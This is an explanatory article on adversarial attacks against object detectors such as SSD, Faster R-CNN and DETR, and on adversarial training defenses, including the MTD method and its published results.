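# Adversarial training of object detectors

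## Object detectors, attacks on them and adversarial training

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image, drawing a rectangle around each one and naming its class. Self-driving cars and video surveillance both rely on it. An object detector is a model that takes an image and outputs a set of boxes, each with class scores. Like other neural networks, detectors fail on deliberately altered images, sometimes when the changes are so small that a person would hardly notice them. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, tested an ordinary detector that scored about 72 out of 100 on unaltered photographs. It scored about 4 after an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

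Adversarial training is the standard defense. At every training step, an attack algorithm alters the images to make the current model do badly on them, and the model then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Researchers first developed this method for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. It is harder to apply to detectors, mostly because of how they are built and trained.

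### From image to boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that later robustness studies often use and that has all the usual parts. An image first enters the backbone, a convolutional network (a stack of learned filters) that turns the pixels into a coarser grid of feature vectors. In Faster R-CNN the grid has one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction, so an image 1000 pixels wide and 600 high becomes a grid of about 60 by 40 cells. The backbone usually starts from weights already trained to classify ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The layers built on top of the backbone for detection are the head.

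At each cell the head places nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. That makes roughly 20,000 candidate boxes for the image. For each anchor the network outputs a score for whether the box holds an object of any kind, and four offsets that move and stretch it. If the anchor has centre $(x_a, y_a)$, width $w_a$ and height $h_a$, and the adjusted box has centre $(x, y)$, width $w$ and height $h$, the offsets are

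$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \quad t_y = \frac{y - y_a}{h_a}, \quad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a}, \quad t_h = \log\frac{h}{h_a}.$$

For an anchor 128 pixels square, $t_x = 0.25$ moves the box 32 pixels to the right, and $t_w = \log 1.5$ widens it to 192 pixels.

Many anchors near the same object end up as almost the same box. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a fixed amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. In Faster R-CNN this leaves about 2,000 boxes, and the 300 or so with the highest scores go on to a second stage. There the network takes the features inside each box, outputs a score for every class and one for "background", and corrects the box again. A last round of NMS yields the detections.

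Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which first proposes boxes and then classifies them. Single-stage detectors skip the proposals. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) attaches a set of default boxes, another name for anchors, to every cell of several grids, with fine grids for small objects and coarse grids for large ones. The network directly outputs class scores and four offsets for each default box. With $c$ classes and $k$ default boxes per cell, a grid of $m$ by $n$ cells gives $(c+4)kmn$ numbers. The first version of YOLO, from *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), predicts fewer boxes, with two for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid, or 98 per image. *FCOS* (2019) uses no anchors. For each grid location inside a true box, the network learns to output class scores and the distances from that location to the box's four sides. An extra output lowers the score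 of boxes predicted from locations far from an object's centre.

All these designs use NMS, though YOLO gains only two or three points from it. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that does not use NMS. DETR adds a transformer, a network in which every element of a sequence can draw on every other, and outputs a fixed number of predictions, far more than the number of objects in a typical image. Training pairs each true object with exactly one prediction and pushes all other predictions towards a "no object" class, so the network itself learns to suppress duplicates.

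Robustness researchers still rely heavily on older detector designs. *LipSSD* (2026), for example, builds its defense on SSD and also tests it on FCOS.

### The training loss

To train a detector one has to decide which of its many boxes should answer for which true object. SSD matches each true box to the default box that overlaps it most, and also to any other default box whose overlap exceeds 0.5. The loss for the image is then

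$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha L_{\text{reg}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of matched boxes and $\alpha$ is a weight that Liu and colleagues set to 1.

The classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the correct class, summed over boxes. The correct class is the object's class for a matched box and background for an unmatched one. Unmatched boxes far outnumber matched ones, so SSD keeps only the unmatched boxes with the highest loss, at most three for every matched box. The box-regression loss $L_{\text{reg}}$, which some papers call localization loss, compares the predicted offsets with the offsets that would put the default box exactly on the true one. It covers only matched boxes, since a background box has no correct position.

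Other detectors keep the same two parts but vary the details. Faster R-CNN's proposal stage treats an anchor as an object if its overlap with a ground-truth box is above 0.7 and as background if the overlap is below 0.3, and it mostly ignores the anchors in between. DETR sums a class term and a box term over its one-to-one pairs.

This loss does not include NMS, so an attack that follows its gradient acts on the raw boxes, before NMS removes duplicates. NMS still affects the outcome, as Zhang and Wang point out, because it uses both class scores and box positions to prune boxes. Corrupting either one can eliminate a correct detection.

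### Scoring a detector

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, if a true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size is shifted 20 pixels to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A prediction counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true object reaches a chosen threshold. If two predictions match the same object, only the one with the higher score counts as correct.

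Average precision (AP) combines this with the ranking of the scores. Suppose a test set contains three dogs and the detector outputs four dog boxes, which are sorted from highest score to lowest. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the three dogs found so far.

| Score | IoU with a dog | Correct at threshold 0.5? | Precision | Recall |
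|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 (first dog) | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 (second dog) | yes | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 (first dog again) | no | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 (third dog) | yes | 3/4 | 3/3 |

AP is the sum of the precision values, each weighted by the gain in recall at that line: $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 + 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac34 = 0.917$. The average of this value over all classes is AP50, which papers usually report as a percentage.

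COCO AP is stricter because it averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, according to the metrics table in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. In the example, the third dog's box stops counting as correct at 0.6 and the second's at 0.7, and no box counts at 0.95. The ten values average 0.483, so the same four boxes score 48.3 on COCO AP and 91.7 on AP50. Many papers call both measures "mAP". The choice of measure also affects what a robustness test can detect. An attack that lowers a box's IoU from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces COCO AP but leaves AP50 unchanged.

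Nearly all the results on adversarial training come from two datasets. One of them, PASCAL VOC, has 20 classes, including person, car, dog and chair. The common protocol is to train on 16,551 images from the 2007 and 2012 editions and test on the 4,952 images in the 2007 test set. Zhang and Wang explain that the 2012 test set can't be used because its annotations are not available, and an attack needs the true boxes to compute the loss.

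COCO is larger and more crowded than PASCAL VOC. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects, an average of 7.7 per image compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. One training image in the 2017 edition contains 63 objects. That edition has about 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. The paper lists 91 categories, of which the detection benchmark uses 80.

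### What the attacker may change

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and may alter. In most of this research, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients through it. The research falls into two groups according to what the attacker may alter.

Under the first threat model, the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. The change $\delta$ to the image $x$ must satisfy $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, so no pixel value moves by more than the budget $\varepsilon$. The usual budget for detectors on PASCAL VOC is 8 out of 255. Zhang and Wang chose it because the altered image still reasonably resembles the original, although they concede the change is noticeable. They saw three kinds of error under such attacks: a box in roughly the right place with the wrong class, an object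 with no box, and a box where no object exists.

Under the second threat model, the attacker may change only one region of the image, called an adversarial patch, but may change it in any way. The patch is plainly visible, and an attacker can often print it and put it in front of a camera, which makes it the more realistic threat to a physical system. With a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern $p$, the altered image is $(1-m)\odot x + m \odot p$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

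Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why tiny changes to every pixel can do so much harm. If an output is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $w$, then moving each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the output by $\varepsilon w n$. The total change grows with $n$ even though the change to each pixel stays small. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and with equal-sized weights its typical effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, SSD's usual input, has 270,000 values, so the aligned change is about 520 times stronger than the noise. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

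### Attacks that follow the gradient

That argument leads directly to their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes how the loss $L$ would respond to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct answer. For a detector, $y$ is the whole list of true boxes and classes.

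FGSM assumes that the slope at the original image holds across the whole budget. Often it does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge and keeps all values between 0 and 255. With $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, a pixel of value 120 that always moves up reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. PGD commonly starts from a random point within the budget. The step size strongly affects the attack's strength.

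An attack on a detector can use the total loss or only one of its parts as $L$. Zhang and Wang showed that published attacks differ mainly in this choice.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. For a classifier it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right),$$

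where $S$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The inner problem is the attack: find the allowed change with the highest loss. The outer problem is training: find weights that keep even that loss low. In practice a training step runs FGSM or a few steps of PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the result. Every attack step needs its own pass forward and backward through the network, so training against ten-step PGD costs roughly eleven times as much as ordinary training.

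If PGD found the exact inner maximum, a low value would guarantee that no allowed change fools the model, but PGD only approximates it. Mądry and colleagues found evidence that the approximation is good. They ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around the same image, and the final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers. They tested classifiers on small images (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10), so their result is not direct evidence about the loss of a detector.

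Adversarial training made classifiers much more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, and its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%, so the benefit depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. The networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in their own tests. Such protection covers only the changes in $S$, so a model trained against small changes to every pixel is not guaranteed to resist patches.

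To get from classifiers to detectors, one replaces the loss. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, write it for an image with $K$ labelled objects, where object $i$ has class $y_i$ and box $b_i$ and the hats mark the detector's output:

$$L_d = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{cls}}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{reg}}(\hat{b}_i, b_i).$$

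Putting $L_d$ in place of $L$ in the min-max problem, with no other change, gives plain adversarial training. Two numbers then describe the trained detector: clean AP, measured on unaltered images, and robust AP, measured on images altered by a stated attack. (The word "adversarial" has an unrelated use in this literature. Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017), in *A-Fast-RCNN*, trained a second network to blank out or rotate parts of a detector's internal features, as practice for natural occlusion and deformation; nobody alters any pixels.)

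The formula looks almost the same as the classifier's, and Zhang and Wang note that it reduces to the classifier's if the image has one label and one box that covers all of it. In real detection, the loss covers two tasks, and an image holds many objects from several classes. Both tasks and all the objects share a single perturbation $\delta$.

Predictions for different objects share pixels, which causes trouble for adversarial training. In Faster R-CNN with the VGG-16 backbone, the output at each cell depends on a window of the image 228 pixels wide, and cells are 16 pixels apart, so each pixel affects about 200 cells and some 1,800 anchors. An attack can only raise or lower the pixel, and FGSM and PGD set the direction by the sign of the summed gradient. Suppose that raising a pixel by one unit would add 3 to the loss on a nearby car and subtract 1 from the loss on the cyclist beside it.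 The sum is positive, so the attack raises the pixel, which makes the car harder to detect but the cyclist slightly easier. The detector then trains on an image that is harder than the original in one place and possibly easier in another.

Classification and box regression can conflict in the same way, even for a single object. Each object adds a term to the sum, so the classes with the most objects in an image tend to determine the direction of the attack. COCO has more than three times as many objects per image as PASCAL VOC, which leaves more room for these conflicts.

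## Choosing which loss the training attack maximises

Since classification and box regression can pull the same pixel in opposite directions, anyone who trains a detector adversarially has to decide what the attack should maximise: the classification loss, the box-regression loss or their sum. Li, Chen and Hu write $A_{\text{cls}}$ for PGD on the classification loss alone and $A_{\text{reg}}$ for PGD on the box-regression loss alone:

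$$A_{\text{cls}}:\quad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{cls}}(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

$$A_{\text{reg}}:\quad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{reg}}(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $y$ is still the whole list of true boxes and classes. Even A_cls needs the boxes, because their positions determine which class each prediction should have. Some detectors have more losses to choose from, such as YOLOv4, which has a separate loss for objectness, the probability that a box contains any object. Choi and Tian (2022) also attack this loss in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*.

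An attack on the total loss moves a pixel exactly as A_cls would wherever the classification gradient is the larger of the two. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* that how often this happens depends on the detector. They used a short round of adversarial training to repair detectors that contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger pattern in the image. When they maximised the total loss of FCOS or YOLOv5, the classification loss accounted for most of the increase, so the attack was nearly the same as one on classification alone. In DINO, a later relative of DETR, the two losses contributed more evenly. They suggest that this is because FCOS and YOLOv5 have separate branches for the two tasks, while DINO shares its attention layers between them.

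Dunnett and colleagues found that attacking only the classification loss repaired detectors better when the backdoor changed an object's label, but made little difference when it made an object disappear. This is weak evidence for leaving box regression out of general adversarial training, because both kinds of backdoor work through class scores, while an ordinary attacker can also move boxes.

### Published attacks, sorted by loss

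The best-known early attacks on detectors are quite different. *ShapeShifter* (2018) is a physical attack on Faster R-CNN, designed to keep working as the camera's distance and angle change. *DPatch* (2018) optimises a small patch, for example 40 by 40 pixels, that disrupts detection of the other objects in the image. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduces DAG, and *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) introduces RAP. Both DAG and RAP make small changes across the whole image.

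Zhang and Wang showed that all four attacks use one or both parts of the detection loss. They also distinguished targeted attacks, which push an output towards a chosen wrong answer, from untargeted ones, which only push it away from the right answer. A_cls and A_reg are both untargeted.

| Attack | Classification loss | Box-regression loss |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | targeted | not used |
| DAG | targeted and untargeted | not used |
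| DPatch | targeted | targeted |
| RAP | untargeted | targeted |

The table simplifies a little. *DPatch* also describes an untargeted version, and the "classification" RAP attacks is only the decision between object and background.

DAG stands for dense adversary generation. It treats detection as a large set of classification problems, one for each proposal in Faster R-CNN, and works as follows:

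1. Run the detector on the clean image and collect its proposals. Xie and colleagues raise the overlap at which NMS deletes a proposal from 0.7 to 0.9, which leaves about 3,000 proposals per image instead of about 300. From these they keep the ones that have an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and give that object's class a confidence above 0.1.
2. Shuffle the classes at random so that none keeps its place. In one image every dog proposal might get the label "sofa" and every sofa proposal the label "bus".
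3. Find the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly and compute the gradient of the loss below over them.
4. Scale this gradient so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5, move the image in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 3. Stop when no proposal is still correct, or after 150 rounds.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{DAG}} = \sum_n \left[ f_{l_n}(x, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x, t_n) \right],$$

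where $f_c(x, t_n)$ is the raw score for class $c$ in proposal $t_n$, $l_n$ is the correct class and $l'_n$ the wrong one from step 2. Lowering the first term is the untargeted part of the attack, and raising the score in the second term is the targeted part. DAG leaves proposals labelled as background alone, so it does not try to create objects in empty areas.

DAG sets no fixed limit on the size of its changes, but they stay small because it usually stops early. Against a VGG-16 detector trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, it stopped after about 41 rounds on average, which limits the change to any pixel to about 21. On a similar detector trained on both the 2007 and 2012 images, DAG lowered AP50 from 72.1 to 3.4. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, AP50 was 72.0, so the damage depended on the pattern of the changes, not just their size.

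RAP attacks an earlier part of the detector, the region proposal network that forms the first stage of Faster R-CNN. Many two-stage detectors contain such a network, and if it outputs no good proposals, the second stage has nothing to classify. At each step, RAP marks a proposal as positive ($z_j = 1$) if its IoU with some true object is above 0.1 and its object score $s_j$ is above 0.4. All other proposals get $z_j = 0$. The attack then minimises the sum of two losses over the positive proposals:

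$$L_{\text{label}} = \sum_j z_j \log s_j$$

$$L_{\text{shape}} = \sum_j z_j \left[ (\Delta x_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j - \tau)^2 \right]$$

Minimising the label loss drives the object scores towards zero. The shape loss pulls the four predicted offsets towards a false target $\tau$, which Li, Tian and colleagues set to 100,000. Real offsets are far smaller, so the attack pushes every box to the right, downwards and towards a larger size. The attack subtracts the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, from the image and repeats this up to 210 times. It stops sooner if no positive proposals remain or if the peak signal-to-noise ratio falls below 30 decibels, which is about the distortion caused by changing every pixel value by 8.

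With $\tau$ this large, the shape loss changes by about 200,000 per unit change in an offset. The label loss changes at a rate of at most 2.5 per unit of score, because positive proposals have scores above 0.4. The shape loss therefore determines nearly all of the direction of an attack that uses both losses, unless the scores respond far more strongly to the pixels than the offsets do.

Li, Tian and colleagues tested RAP on 3,000 COCO images. AP50 fell from 59.2 to 5.1 for Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, and from 64.8 to 17.3 with the much deeper ResNet-152. Gaussian noise lowered the VGG-16 detector's AP50 by only half a point.

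### The damage to undefended detectors

Maximising either loss ruins a detector without defenses. On PASCAL VOC, Zhang and Wang's SSD had an AP50 of 72.1 on clean images. This fell to about 4 at a budget of 2, and at a budget of 8 it fell to 1.5 under A_cls and 0.0 under A_reg. DAG lowered the same detector to 0.3 and RAP to 6.6. SSD has no proposal stage, so DAG and RAP must have needed some adaptation.

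Li, Chen and Hu later ran both attacks on newer detectors, using 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget in size. DN-DETR is a variant of DETR that trains faster.

| Undefended detector | Dataset | Budget | Clean AP50 | AP50 under A_cls | AP50 under A_reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | PASCAL VOC | 8 | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 8 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 4 | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
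| FCOS | COCO | 4 | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| DN-DETR | COCO | 4 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 |

The two papers disagree about which attack is stronger against SSD, but the gap is only a few points in either direction, which hardly matters at this level of damage. These figures are therefore a poor guide to which loss to train against. The difference between the attacks is much clearer after adversarial training. In Li, Chen and Hu's tests, A_cls damaged the trained detectors far more than A_reg did.

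In Zhang and Wang's pictures, an undefended SSD under A_cls mislabels some objects, misses others and invents new ones. At a budget of 2, one box stays roughly in place but gets the label "dining table". The detector also misses a horse and a person, and reports a chair that isn't there. At a budget of 8 it adds a potted plant. The invented boxes do not line up well with any of the main objects in the image.

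Class scores alone can cause all of these failures. A detector reports a box only if one of its class scores exceeds a threshold. An object disappears when all its scores fall below the threshold, and it gets a wrong label when another class's score rises above the threshold. The detector invents an object when a background box's score rises too far. A_cls raises the loss in whatever way is easiest, without aiming at any one of these outcomes. Dunnett and colleagues call it an indirect substitute for an attack that aims at the threshold.

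Li, Chen and Hu counted errors by type under A_cls for Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR on COCO. Most of the added errors were missed objects and background mistaken for objects, and confusion between classes mattered less. These detectors had already been adversarially trained, so the proportions may differ for undefended ones.

### Why attacking one task harms the other

AP50 alone can't show whether an attack on one task also harms the other, because A_reg could reduce AP50 to zero by moving every box without changing any class scores.

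To separate the two effects, Zhang and Wang measured them separately on an ordinary SSD. They selected the default boxes that had an IoU above 0.5 with a true object and looked at the detector's outputs for them before NMS. For classification they recorded the share of these boxes with the right class, and for box regression the average IoU between the predicted and true boxes. Then they ran one-step attacks with a budget of 8. Attacking either the classification loss or the box-regression loss lowered both class accuracy and box IoU.

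Zhang and Wang give two reasons why an attack on a single loss works so well against a detector. The first is that classification and localisation share a backbone, so a change to the image that corrupts the features for one task tends to corrupt them for the other. The second is that NMS uses scores and positions together. Suppose a dog has two candidate boxes, one with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.85, and another with a score of 0.7 and an IoU of 0.45. NMS normally keeps the first box. If an attack lowers that box's score to 0.6, NMS deletes it and keeps the second. The dog then counts as missed at an IoU threshold of 0.5, although neither box has moved. An attack on positions can also make NMS delete a good detection, by pushing one person's box onto a neighbour's.

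The cross-task experiment took its measurements before NMS, so only the shared backbone can explain the result. NMS adds to the damage in the final detections. The experiment used a single attack step and one type of detector, so it shows that attacking one task harms the other, but not how much a stronger attack would harm it.

This overlap helps adversarial training, but it is incomplete. Training on A_cls images exposes the detector to some corruption of its boxes, and training on A_reg images exposes it to some corruption of its classes. Still, one attack may not be able to replace the other. When Zhang and Wang trained one detector against each attack, neither detector did better on every test.

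### Which boxes the attack counts

Both losses depend on the assignment of predictions to true objects. The gradient measures only how the loss changes with the pixels, with that assignment held fixed. If the assignment changes between two steps of PGD, the second step maximises a different function from the first.

In SSD, an attack does not change which default boxes are assigned to which true boxes, because neither set of boxes depends on the pixel values. Recomputing the assignment at every step therefore gives the same result. FCOS is similar, since it assigns grid locations by whether they lie inside a true box. However, among unmatched boxes, SSD's loss includes only those with the highest loss, and an attack can change which boxes those are.

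Faster R-CNN's region proposal network matches fixed anchors to true boxes, much as SSD does. But its second stage classifies proposals whose positions and scores depend on the image, so altering the image yields new proposals. Xie and colleagues found that if they attacked only the original few hundred, the detector could still classify the new ones correctly. DAG therefore starts from about 3,000 proposals, so that nearly every plausible box lies within a few pixels of one the attack has covered. The attack grew stronger as the number of proposals rose. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) describes the same problem and addresses it the same way. Implementations of DAG may differ, because *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) restates it with proposals from the current, altered image instead of the clean one.

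RAP updates its set of positive proposals as the image changes. Once a proposal's object score drops below 0.4, RAP removes it from both losses and stops attacking it. If later steps happen to raise the score enough, RAP adds the proposal back.

In detectors without a proposal stage, detections can also shift away from the boxes under attack. *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (2023) reports that after an attack on the detected points near an object's centre, new detections may appear elsewhere on the same object, with barely any loss of AP. Nearly all of these new points had scores just below the detection threshold before the attack. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, found a related problem with patches. If the attack targets only the highest-scoring box, that box keeps changing during the optimisation, which slows it down and weakens the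 result. They instead attack all the boxes that detect the object and weight each by its IoU with the true box.

A compromise is to choose the targets once and then track them during the attack. Li, Xu and colleagues (*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, 2023) select a fixed number of good proposals for each true object on the clean image, some by IoU and some by score. At every step they attack the current outputs that best match these proposals, so each object keeps the same number of targets even though the boxes change. The method needs only the detector's raw outputs, and it worked on sixteen detectors with very different designs.

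The assignment is least stable in DETR and its relatives. *DETOUR* (2026), which describes a backdoor attack on DETR, sets out how the detector finds its one-to-one pairs. An algorithm called Hungarian matching chooses the prediction $\sigma(i)$ for each true object $i$ so as to minimise the total cost:

$$\sigma = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_i C(i, \sigma(i)).$$

The cost $C$ is low if the prediction gives the object's class a high probability and places its box close to the true one. The probability and the box both depend on the pixels, so an attack can change the matching itself.

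For example, suppose the matching cost is the distance between the boxes minus the probability of the right class. Prediction A gives a dog a probability of 0.9 at a distance of 0.1, for a cost of −0.8. Prediction B gives it 0.6 at a distance of 0.2, for a cost of −0.4. The matching picks A, and A_cls starts to lower A's dog score. When that score reaches 0.4, A's cost has risen to −0.3, so the dog is now matched to B and A's correct class becomes "no object". From this step on, maximising the classification loss makes A look less like "no object", which can bring back the detection the attack had just suppressed.

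Dunnett and colleagues encountered this problem when they attacked DINO. They replaced the one-to-one matching inside the attack with a simpler rule that counts every prediction with an IoU above 0.5 with the chosen object as a match. With this change, the repaired detectors resisted the backdoor much better and recovered more of the true objects. Their experiments tested backdoors, not robust AP, but the same switching of matches can occur in any multi-step A_cls attack on a detector of this family. It is easy to overlook in simple attacks such as those in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024), which extends FGSM and two other classifier attacks to DETR using only its class predictions.

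The simpler rule suits A_cls better than A_reg because A_reg moves the predicted boxes. Once a prediction's IoU falls below 0.5, it drops out of the loss and the attack stops targeting it. Keeping the clean image's assignment for all steps avoids this, but another prediction may then come to match the object without being attacked. A one-step attack computes the assignment only once, so this choice does not arise.

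## Combining the classification and box attacks in training

Zhang and Wang's method, MTD (short for multi-task domain), runs both A_cls and A_reg on every training image and trains on whichever result gives the larger total loss. Plain adversarial training takes the simpler approach of attacking the sum of the two losses. Zhang and Wang expected this to work badly because the gradients of the two losses interfere with each other.

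### How far the two gradients disagree

Zhang and Wang computed the gradients of the classification and box losses with respect to the image and plotted them against each other, with a dot for each pixel value. The dots didn't lie along a rising diagonal, as they would if the two gradients matched, and the gradients covered different ranges of values. When the gradients differ in size, one loss can determine the direction in which most pixels change. No small change to a pixel can raise both losses if their gradients have opposite signs there.

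They also ran A_cls and A_reg from many random points within the budget around one photograph. To compare the attacked images, they projected them onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. The two clouds of points overlapped only partly, which fits their earlier finding that an attack on one task does some damage to the other. However, t-SNE distorts distances, so the plot doesn't measure how much the two sets of images overlap. It also doesn't show the share of pixels on which the two losses disagree.

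Choi and Tian made the same kind of projection for YOLOv4 on an image from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car. Their classification and box clouds did not overlap. They concede in a footnote that an image attacking both tasks may still exist and that more samples might reveal it.

### The MTD algorithm

MTD changes the inner problem of adversarial training. Instead of searching all allowed images, it searches only those that are worst for one of the two tasks:

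$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{x' \in S_{\text{cls}} \cup S_{\text{reg}}} L(\theta, x', y) \right).$$

Here $S_{\text{cls}}$ is the set of images within the budget that maximise the classification loss, and $S_{\text{reg}}$ is the set that maximise the box-regression loss. In practice, Zhang and Wang approximate each set with a single FGSM step. For every batch of 32 images, the algorithm runs as follows:

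1. For each image $x$, draw a random starting point $\tilde{x}$ within the budget.
2. Take one full-sized step up the classification loss: $x_{\text{cls}} = \Pi(\tilde{x} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{cls}}(\theta, \tilde{x}, y)))$.
3. Take one full-sized step up the box-regression loss from the same starting point: $x_{\text{reg}} = \Pi(\tilde{x} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{reg}}(\theta, \tilde{x}, y)))$.
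4. Compute the total loss $L$ on both images. Keep $x_{\text{cls}}$ if its loss is larger and $x_{\text{reg}}$ otherwise.
5. Average the total loss over the kept images and update the weights to lower it.

In step 4, the algorithm chooses between the two attacks separately for each image, so one batch can contain both. With either attack, it updates the weights using the total loss on the attacked images only.

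Because of the random start, a single step often falls short of the full budget. With a budget of 8, a pixel value that starts 3 above the original and moves up would reach 11, and the projection returns it to 8. One that starts 3 below and moves up reaches only 5. If the starting points are spread evenly, about half of the pixel values change by the full 8 and the others by anything from 0 to 8, for an average of about 6. The training attack is therefore milder than the multi-step PGD usually used to test the finished detector.

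Later papers do not all use this version, so results labelled "MTD" may come from somewhat different methods. In *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) count 23 backward passes for each MTD update because they assume ten PGD steps for each task. The single-step version needs five by the same count. Li, Chen and Hu write MTD as an attack that takes the larger of the two losses for each object and maximises the sum over objects. That attack could change the class of one object and the box of its neighbour in the same image, which the original does not aim to do.

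### What MTD gained in its first tests

Zhang and Wang trained SSD from scratch on PASCAL VOC in four ways, all with an attack budget of 8. The four ways differed only in which images the attack could produce. All results are AP50.

| Loss attacked in training | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
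| Classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box regression only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Compared with attacking the sum, MTD gained 9.3 points on clean images, 10.8 under A_cls and 4.7 under A_reg. It gained less under DAG (2.1 points) and RAP (4.1 points), which were not used in its training. Compared with attacking classification alone, its only large gain was 7.3 points under A_cls.

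In Zhang and Wang's table, the detector trained only against box attacks surprisingly resisted A_cls better than the detector trained against A_cls itself. Chen and colleagues report the opposite order for ten-step A_cls: 23.6 for classification-only training and 14.6 for box-only training. Zhang and Wang don't report how much their results varied across repeated runs, so differences of two or three points in their table may mean little.

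Training with MTD also made other detectors more robust. For SSD with two other backbones and for three other single-stage detectors, including YOLOv3, AP50 rose from below 1 to between 23 and 29 under DAG, and from below 9 to between 39 and 49 under RAP. On COCO, an ordinary SSD with the VGG-16 backbone scored 39.8 on clean images and 2.8 under RAP. MTD lowered the clean score to 27.8 and raised the RAP score to 16.5. With a DarkNet-53 backbone, the MTD detector scored 20.9 on clean images and 18.8 under RAP. Small objects and objects that look alike remained difficult.

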